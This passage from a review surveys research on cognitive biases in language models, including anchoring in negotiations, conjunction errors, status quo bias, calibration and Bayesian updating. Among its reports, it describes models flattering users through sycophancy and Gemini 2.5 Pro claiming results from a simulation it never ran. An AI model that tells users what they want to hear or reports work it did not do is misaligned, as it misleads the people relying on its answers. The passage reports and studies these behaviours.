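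In the base-rate experiment, the models had to estimate how likely a person is to have a condition after a positive test. If 1% of people have it, and the test flags 90% of those who do and 10% of those who don't, the answer by Bayes' rule is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.33%. People often neglect the 1% and answer far too high. All six configurations were within 0.03 percentage points of the correct answer on average, so the problems were too easy to reveal a bias. When Jhang later put such numbers into prose and asked for a single direct estimate from 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B was off by 37.3 points on average over eight problems.

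To test conjunctions, Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and records the birds he sees. The model estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, and the probability that he both drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. The second estimate should not be higher than the first. When the model gave its estimates in separate calls, the conjunction was higher by an average of 13.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 9.6 for gpt-oss-120b. For the commercial models, the average difference was between −1.5 and 0.1 points. When Jhang put the statements in one prompt, the conjunction was lower on average for every model. A single prompt makes the rule easier to see but also removes the noise between calls, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two effects.

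### Bargaining over a price

Anchors also matter in negotiations, where the seller usually makes the first offer. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of LLMs bargain twice over each of 161 items from an online marketplace. In one condition, the seller had no special instructions. In another, it was instructed to open above its target price. In a third, the seller had the same instruction and the buyer was warned about this tactic.

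They scored the outcome for the buyer as follows:

buyer's score = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

The score is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays the highest acceptable price, which the researchers set for scoring and did not tell the models. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, which puts the highest acceptable price at $2,244. Without the tactic, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two sides agreed on $2,150, a score of 94 / 714 = 0.13. With the tactic, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450, a score of −206 / 714 = −0.29.

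| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model built on Qwen2.5) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |

Every buyer did worse when the seller opened with a high price, and a warning recovered only part of the loss for every buyer except QwQ. The evidence is mixed for Takenami and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning reduces anchoring. QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning, but o1 lost less than GPT-4o only with a warning, and about as much without one (0.40 against 0.38).

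It is also unclear how much of the loss is due to bias. An opening price is evidence of what a seller will accept, so some movement towards it is reasonable. The instruction may also have changed how the seller bargained later. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200 but the agreed price rose by $300, because the seller came down by less. The buyer's failure to recover after a warning is better evidence of bias. GPT-4o buyers also reported more satisfaction with the more expensive deals in 32 of the 50 cases examined, possibly because they had talked the seller down from a higher price. All the models in this study date from 2024 or early 2025.

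### Where anchoring happens inside the network

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, also tried to find the parts of a network that carry the anchor's influence. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, before and after instruction tuning, on 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor, and the control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens.

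An LLM computes a raw score for each option before turning the scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the score of the option that matched the anchor from the score of the correct option. In all four models, the anchor reduced this difference. It also moved the average answer by 2% to 20% of the range of options.

To find the connections responsible, the researchers ranked those between the network's components by their estimated effect on the score difference. They then ran the control prompt, keeping its values in the top-ranked connections and replacing all others with values from the anchored prompt. If the score difference stayed close to its control value, the top-ranked connections accounted for the anchor's effect. The researchers summarized the results on a scale that has a maximum of 1 and rewards recovering the effect with few connections. The best method scored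 between 0.915 and 0.971 when applied to connections, and between 0.602 and 0.714 when applied to whole components. The bias therefore seems to lie in how information flows between components rather than in a few biased components.

High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning changed the important connections more than switching between high and low anchors did. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B recovered 92% of the effect in that model, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% of the same effect. A repair that developers design before tuning might therefore fail afterwards. The strongest influence was in the early layers of Llama and in the middle to late layers of Qwen.

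This method explains one multiple-choice measure of anchoring in small models, and that measure depends heavily on the number of answer options. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of the questions when there were nine options, but on only 2% when there were two.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, studied anchoring without looking inside the network. He divided each prompt into four parts, tried all 16 combinations and calculated how much the anchor contributed on average to the probability of each answer from 0% to 100%. Higher anchors mostly raised the estimates of six small, older models, but the anchor's calculated contribution did not always change in the same direction, so a shift in the answer is a poor guide to how much a particular part of the prompt contributed.

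### Equivalent wordings and repeated estimates

Earlier framing tests gave conflicting results for LLMs, and the decision model Jev made the same choices when the wording changed, though its probabilities shifted. Framing effects are hard to assess partly because many framing problems have no agreed numerical answer, but Jhang's follow-up experiments include some that do. A question describes two groups that make up 60% and 40% of a population, and gives either their success rates or their failure rates. Both versions ask for the overall success rate. If the success rates are 35% and 55%, the answer is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 55% = 43%, and it is the same when the question instead gives the failure rates, 65% and 45%.

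On unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the two versions differed by 13.1 percentage points on average. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b answered both versions almost identically. In a later experiment, Jhang compared four ways of asking on Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6. The table gives the four models' averages in percentage points.

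| What the prompt asked for | Error on Bayes problems | Error on framing problems | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| The arithmetic in steps | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Writing out the arithmetic eliminated the gap, which suggests that the models had miscalculated rather than been drawn to the more favourable description. The failure version needs an extra subtraction, which adds another chance of error.

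Asking for several estimates is a popular idea because people's errors partly cancel when they average two of their own guesses. Here it helped with framing but increased the error on the Bayes problems, and asking for weights as well made both worse. That harm came from asking for the weights rather than from applying them, since the errors changed by less than 0.1 points when Jhang averaged the estimates from the last row without their weights. The improvement on framing came largely from Gemma, so it may not hold for other models.

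The main study's results were also uneven. Asking for five weighted estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 and raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20, but both changes could be noise. Of Jhang's 45 planned formal tests, 11 found an effect in a definite direction. Only one of these effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth attention, and it was harmful. When told that an outcome had happened, gpt-oss-120b fell short of 100% by 7.2 points with one estimate and by 17.9 with five. Sonnet 5.5 improved on the same task, with its shortfall dropping from 24.9 points to 20.7.

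Writing out the arithmetic doesn't help with moral questions, which have no numerical answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that LLMs' moral advice depended on whether the question was worded for a "yes" or a "no", a pattern not found in people. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people do.

### Labels that mark the current state

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. Jhang tested it with 32 everyday decisions, such as software settings and subscriptions. The model estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person described. The prompt labeled one of the options as the current state, and said that the label was random and switching cost nothing. Other versions labeled one option as a prefilled default, also random, or as the recommendation of an independent adviser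 who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The table shows how many percentage points higher an option's probability was when it had the label than when the other option did.

| Model | Current state | Default | Adviser's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −0.5 | 0.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.6 | 0.0 | 71.9 |
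| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 | 1.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | −0.5 | 64.9 |

The models followed the informed adviser and largely ignored the random labels. No formal test found an effect of either label, but this does not rule one out. The interval for the current-state label in gpt-oss-120b runs from −7.6 to 5.5 points, which includes biases large enough to matter in practice.

A larger study found a strong preference for the status quo. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), its researchers put each of more than 7,500 queries to at least six of 11 LLMs, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. The queries were about vehicles, recipes, home heating and policies that affect the climate. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. As another measure,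 DeWeerdt (2026) reports in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* that, across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping the status quo than changing it, even when it was bad for the climate.

The two studies are compatible because their questions differed. Jhang's prompts removed every good reason to favour the current option, but an existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and abandoning it has drawbacks. A model may answer as if both were true unless the prompt rules them out. The kind of decision also matters. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports no clear bias in the Waterloo team's questions on recipes and home heating, which are closer to Jhang's everyday choices. Jhang also asked for a probability, while the policy test required a yes or no. Rejecting a new plan is a form of inaction, which LLMs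 seem to favour.

Agreement with the user may explain some of the rest. The Waterloo researchers say the models reinforced decisions the user had already made, so the existing plan was also the user's own, whereas Jhang's stories were about someone else. A test could separate status quo bias from agreement with the user by describing an existing plan that the user opposes.

How much of the 36-point difference counts as bias therefore depends on what a reasonable adviser would infer from a plan already being in place. The team's result on electric cars is similarly hard to interpret. The models recommended an electric car more often to a user in Norway than to one in Canada, but in both countries less often than people there already buy one. The low rates are a problem if the aim is to cut emissions, but they do not show that the advice was wrong for any particular buyer, since good advice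 need not match market shares. Seth Wynes, a Waterloo professor, says that favouring the status quo might be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice.

### The user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user's opinion, like a number in a prompt, can be evidence. Someone who prefers one of two programming tools may know that tool better, and advice should take that into account. Their opinion on a historical date is much weaker evidence and should not change the answer of a model that has learned the date.

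A test needs at least two versions of each question to detect sycophancy, because a model that agrees with a user may have held the same view anyway. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) uses 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers, and six models. One question is whether a small team should build its software on REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. The researchers first force the model to choose, which fixes its own position. They then present the user as the person facing the decision and state which way the user leans. For a model that prefers REST, there are three pure patterns:

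| Pattern | Advice when the user leans towards REST | Advice when the user leans towards GraphQL |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | REST | GraphQL |
| Conviction | REST | REST |
| Abstention | Neither | Neither |

When asked simply to argue for one side, all six models argued either side about equally well, with almost no trace of their own position. When the user asked for advice, all six shifted towards their own position, though by very different amounts. On questions of public policy, some models almost always went along with the user, some argued for their own view, and others declined to take a side. LLMs therefore differ in how far they agree with their users, and a test of sycophancy alone would score models that steer users towards their own view as unbiased.

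Contested questions have no correct answer, so a model that agrees with whatever the user thinks about them is inconsistent rather than factually wrong. Moral disputes allow a stricter test because either party can present the same dispute, and a model that tells each of them they are in the right contradicts itself, whoever was at fault. *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, includes such cases. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) summarises the benchmark's results as showing that models tend to protect users' positive self-image and affirm both sides of a moral conflict.

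Giving way to a user on a factual question is an error unless the user offers new evidence. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) covers a report in which chatbots gave way on climate questions when users pushed back.

### What a formula ignores

Like the credit-scoring formula, a formula that predicts a used car's price from its model, age and mileage is unaffected by anything that isn't an input, such as the seller's asking price or what the buyer hopes to hear. But if the asking price is an input, the formula can learn anchoring from past sales in which high asking prices raised the final price.

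The same immunity makes the formula ignore relevant information. If the seller mentions that the gearbox has failed, the predicted price stays the same until someone adds a field for the gearbox and collects enough examples to estimate its weight. The LLMs in Jhang's experiment used the informed adviser's recommendation without such preparation, and it moved their probabilities by 50 to 72 points. None of these studies gave a formula and an LLM the same task, so this comparison rests on how the two systems work, not on measured error rates.

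Someone who uses an LLM can get part of the formula's protection by deleting a cue from the prompt before the model reads it. This is safer than telling the model to ignore the cue, which left most of the estimates slightly too low in Jhang's hindsight experiment. But the user has to know in advance which details are irrelevant, as the designer of a formula does.

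## Errors in judging probabilities

Probability judgements can go wrong in two ways. They can contradict one another, as when someone rates rain and wind together as more likely than rain alone. They can also be fully consistent with one another but far from how often the events happen.

### The rules and a worked example

Apart from Bayes' rule and the rule that a conjunction is never likelier than its parts, tests of LLMs rely mainly on two others:

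- A disjunction is never less likely than either of its parts: P(A or B) ≥ P(A).
- An event and its opposite add up to certainty: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use betting to show why contradictory probabilities matter. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and someone gives them probabilities of 60% and 50%. That person should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the first event happens, and $0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and return $1, so the person loses $0.10 whichever event happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

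The medical-test problem has a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It is easier to follow as a count of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 people who don't have it. So 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or 8.33%, have the disease.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (hit rate / false-positive rate)

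The odds start at 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them by 90% / 10% = 9, which gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A second positive result from an independent test multiplies them by 9 again, to 9 to 11, which is a probability of 45%.

The models in Jhang's experiment gave almost exact answers to problems of this kind. Errors are more common when the question contains no numbers or when the evidence arrives in stages.

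### Conjunctions in an election forecast

GPT-3.5 broke the conjunction rule more often than people did in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023). In 18 of 20 trials, it judged a woman more likely to be an artist who likes to read than to be an artist. Ten of 20 people made the same mistake.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found the reverse with a newer model. They used an existing study in which Americans estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states and combinations of states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state.

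| | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgements that broke the rule | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| Share of these in which the conjunction beat both parts | 0.5% | 37.0% |
| Disjunction judgements that broke the rule | 18.7% | 57.5% |
| Average gap between 100% and the two candidates' combined chances in a state | 0.004 points | 24.8 points |

The comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat. Both groups were told to give a first impression, but GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which includes a medium amount of reasoning. It also had information about who had won. That doesn't explain the low error rate, however, because the rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers asked about the 2028 election instead and named no candidates.

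Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's errors are systematic rather than random. They liken the pattern to one described by a theory from quantum probability, in which considering one event changes the judged likelihood of the next. Under that theory, a conjunction can be judged more likely than one of its parts, but never more likely than both.

Ordinary noise could produce much the same pattern. GPT-5's average estimates imply that Trump has about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. A candidate who wins Ohio would almost certainly win Missouri too, so the chance of winning both is barely below 68%. A small error that raised the estimate for winning both to 70% would break the rule for Ohio, but it would take an error of more than 23 points to exceed the 91% for Missouri as well.

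The design also allowed such slips. GPT-5 could see only its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first. It could therefore check one candidate's chances in a state against the other's, and it was almost perfect at keeping these consistent. By the time it reached most questions about two states, it could no longer see its single-state answers.

### Passing one rule and failing another

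*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models on conjunctions and on a rule that looks even easier, which is that a probability should rise or fall steadily as the evidence in one direction gets stronger. The dose-response test for this rule uses four versions of a scenario, each with stronger evidence than the last. For example, a student's chance of passing an exam should not drop as preparation increases from two hours to five, ten and twenty. The table gives the error rates in English.

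| Model | Conjunction errors | Dose-response pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

Random answers would put about half the pairs in the wrong order, so an error rate of 30% is poor. The zero rates for conjunctions are uncertain because they appear to come from only about 20 comparisons per model, since all the rates are multiples of 5%. But Sonnet also made no conjunction errors in eight of nine other languages, and its error rate in the ninth was 5%.

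Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training after the text-predicting stage corrects a one-step rule more easily than a sequence of consistent updates. The wording of a conjunction question also contains a clue to the error, since "A and B" includes A, whereas a dose-response question shows one level of evidence with no indication that there are others.

Noise may matter too, because it does more damage when the right answers are close together. If two answers should differ by d points, and each scatters around its proper value with a standard deviation of s, then

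chance of the wrong order = Φ(−d / (s√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If s is 4 points and neighbouring steps of evidence should differ by 3 points, the order comes out wrong 30% of the time. With the same s, the error rate is 0.4% for a conjunction that should be 15 points below its part. A model could therefore pass the conjunction test and fail the evidence test even if it grasped both rules equally well. Averaging repeated answers would reduce the noise. Cho and Koshiyama ran their items five to ten times, and if they averaged the runs before comparing steps, noise explains less of the failure.

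The main part of *OptimismBench* tests whether an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Sixteen models estimated the probability of success in 60 everyday scenarios and, separately, the probability of failure. The score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had one, with averages from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The other two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

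The label is misleading because the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, in which success and failure are interchangeable. A model that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score 0, however wrong it was. A model that answered 70% for success and 15% for failure would count as pessimistic. The score measures a tendency to rate whatever the question mentions as too likely or too unlikely. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave averages of 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure.

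The skew disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. Cho and Koshiyama compared text-predicting models with the chat models built from them. The added training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs.

GPT-5.4 had a skew of 10 points. Its predecessor GPT-5 was almost perfect on the same rule in the election study, but there it could usually see its earlier answer. Filbry and colleagues directly tested the effect of seeing earlier answers. They asked three models for related forecasts, such as the probability that a film would reach a certain rating, and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. When each question had its own chat, models contradicted themselves in more than half the scenarios for almost every rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30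 for Google's smaller Gemma 4. The strict standard inflates the rate for separate chats, since a one-point difference between two wordings of a question already counts as a Dutch book. Even so, someone who collects probabilities from separate chats cannot assume that they are consistent.

### Base rates about men and women

In a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, people used a base rate (more men than women are pilots) in their own estimates, but criticised someone else for similar reasoning about doctors. Vitali and Banaji repeated the study in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) with two models that are now several generations old, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

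In the main experiment, each model went through 840 sessions with two parts. In the first part, it learned that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated how likely each was to be the pilot, and estimated again after learning that one of them had talked to air traffic control. It also estimated how often pilots and flight attendants do this, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate what its second estimate should have been. The models' second estimates were close to the calculated ones, as people's were.

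After some unrelated questions, the model was told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. A "Person X" then claimed that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated the claim from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. The 348 people in the original study gave median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale. Claude's was 1, and Claude rated the claim 1 for fairness and justice every time.

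Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' own numbers offer a defence. In an earlier experiment with a doctor and a nurse, the models estimated in at least 99% of sessions that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor:

P(doctor given surgery) = 1, for the man and the woman alike

By Bayes' rule, they are then equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. But many participants in the original study thought that some nurses do perform surgery. If so, the base rate still matters a little, and their criticism of Person X is harder to defend.

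The models' treatment of other jobs is better evidence of inconsistency. They judged Person X just as harshly for saying that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had, or for making similar claims about firefighters and construction workers. Plenty of people pour concrete without working in construction, so the base rate should affect the judgment there. People judged Person X less harshly for the claims about these jobs than for the one about doctors. Claude's ratings also affected how it shared out imaginary money. It gave Person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave Person X and the other person almost the same amount.

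### Confidence in an answer

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions, three times each. For each question, the model chose an option and stated the probability that it was right. Some questions required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some asked for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

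The main measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Random guesses that are right 25% of the time, each given with 25% confidence, score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
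| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Five models scored worse than random guessing, but the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet scores 0.24. The last column measures calibration more directly. It shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, grouped by stated confidence.

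By that measure the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, did better than every model, but one person can't represent people in general. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions, while Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on the supposedly unknowable questions but were right much more often than that, so the options may have contained clues.

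Stated confidence may also leave out information in the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right can be read from a model's internal activity, but that its stated confidence follows a nearly unrelated pattern. Adjusting the activity to align the two reduced the calibration error.

### The same evidence for an LLM and a Bayesian program

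A Bayesian network is an earlier kind of AI system built to handle probabilities. Its designer lists the variables, draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, and enters the probability of each effect given its causes. A program then computes every other probability from these by multiplying and adding. The network can't rate a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts. For the medical test, it has two variables, disease and result, and needs only the 1%, the 90% and the 10% to compute the probability of disease after a positive result, which comes out as 8.33% every time.

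This guarantees that the network's probabilities are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If 20% of the patients at a particular clinic have the disease, the odds after a positive result are 1/4 × 9 = 9/4, a probability of 69%. A network that still uses the 1% base rate will give 8.33%. The arrows can also be wrong. If a second test only repeats the first test's error, it adds no evidence, but a network that treats the two tests as independent will raise the probability from 8.33% to 45%.

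Filbry and colleagues compared LLMs with an exact Bayesian calculation. They invented families of proteins, each with its own distribution of measurements. They gave the model all the distributions, the starting probabilities and the experimental results, and asked it to identify the protein.

One example had four equally likely proteins and a single measurement of −1.4657. The measurement has a probability density of 0.354 under the first protein, 0.012 under the third, and practically zero under the others. Bayes' rule gives the first protein a probability of 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. Gemma 4 answered 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it.

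To measure how far an LLM's probabilities q are from the correct probabilities p, Filbry and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all hypotheses of p × ln(p / q)

It is 0 when the two agree and about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. It becomes very large when the LLM gives a probability near zero to a hypothesis that is still possible. This is a serious mistake because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

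Over 40 runs with eight proteins each, all five models tested without reasoning gave probabilities that were far from correct. By the end, the probability they gave the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 matched the program throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of room to finish.

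A harder version has no exact formula, so even the Bayesian program must estimate the answer from random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted this version with and without the ability to run code.

| Protein | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, reasoning and code | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
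| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

Without code, Gemini identified random sampling as the right method but then reported results from a simulation it had never run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave two of the four proteins a probability of zero. With code, it wrote a correct program, in effect a Bayesian one, that did the calculation by drawing a million samples per protein.

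The task suits a program well because the researchers supplied every distribution. Conversations rarely supply them, and the evidence from conversations is less favourable to LLMs. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven smaller models evidence over many turns. The larger of these did better, but their updates matched the Bayesian answer only occasionally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that LLMs' updates were roughly Bayesian at first but got worse over long interactions.

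Developers can train an LLM to imitate a Bayesian program's decisions, but making the right decisions doesn't prove that the LLM holds the right beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many different beliefs lead to the same choice. For example, someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and someone who thinks it is 95% likely may both take an umbrella.

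Another approach gives each system the part of the task it does better. In Feng, Zhou and colleagues' *BIRD* (2024), an LLM proposes the factors that bear on a question, and a Bayesian network computes the probability from them. The results were 30% better than the LLM's direct estimates. However, the network can't take into account any factor the LLM leaves out.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 LLMs and a group of people problems about two possible causes of one effect. Most of the LLMs followed the rules more closely than the people did and didn't share their typical biases. The people's answers suggested that they were also allowing for causes the problem hadn't mentioned. This is an error when a problem lists every cause, but problems outside such tests seldom do.

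## Consistency of choices and preferences

Preferences can contradict one another, just as probabilities can, even when nobody can say which option is really better. For example, if someone prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea, no ranking can describe their preferences. Expected utility theory is the usual standard of consistency for preferences, and researchers have tested whether LLMs' choices meet it.

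### What expected utility requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed the theory in 1944. In its standard form, it places four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
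- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

The first two conditions are enough to rank a list of options and give each one a number, its utility. With all four, the numbers cover gambles as well:

utility of a gamble = sum over its outcomes of probability × utility of the outcome

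Breaking transitivity can cost money. Suppose the holidaymaker holds a ticket to the city. They would pay $10 to swap it for the mountains, another $10 to swap that for the sea, and another $10 to swap back to the city. They end up with the ticket they started with and $30 less. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that a trading partner could use such a "money pump" against an LLM that makes deals for a user.

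The theory allows people to have different preferences. One person may avoid gambles because a second $1,000 would mean less to them than the first, while another may enjoy the risk. But the theory assigns the same utility to two gambles with the same outcomes and probabilities, however they are described.

### The same money described twice

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of questions that leads most people to break this rule.

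| | Money given first | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | $1,000 | Win $500 | 50% chance of winning $1,000, otherwise nothing |
| Second question | $2,000 | Lose $500 | 50% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the certain option in the first question and the gamble in the second. But the certain option leaves them with $1,500 in both questions, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000, each with a 50% chance. If w is what a person already owns, taking the certain option in the first question means that

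U(w + 1,500) > ½ × U(w + 1,000) + ½ × U(w + 2,000)

Taking the gamble in the second question implies the reverse inequality, and no utility function of total wealth can satisfy both. Choosing the certain option both times or the gamble both times is consistent.

Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory. People judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing $1,000 therefore feels less than twice as bad as losing $500, which makes the gamble on a loss attractive.

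### Four families of models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 LLMs this pair and 15 other tasks from psychology. Six of the 16 tasks concern preferences, and the other ten concern beliefs, on topics such as base rates, conjunctions and anchoring.

| Family | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
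| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |

GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2022 and the other models from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe systems several generations old. Each model did each task 100 times. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (matching the typical human error) or neither. The table gives the share of human-like answers from the four larger models on the preference tasks, with the share of rational answers in brackets.

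| Task | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair with gains and losses | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 0% (100%) |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses above equal gains) | 0% (100%) | 66% (34%) | 88% (12%) | 0% (100%) |
| Probability weighting (overrating small chances) | 0% (92%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (28%) |
| Narrow framing (judging a choice in isolation) | 81% (19%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
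| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Hyperbolic discounting (impatience about the near future) | 0% (100%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (7%) |

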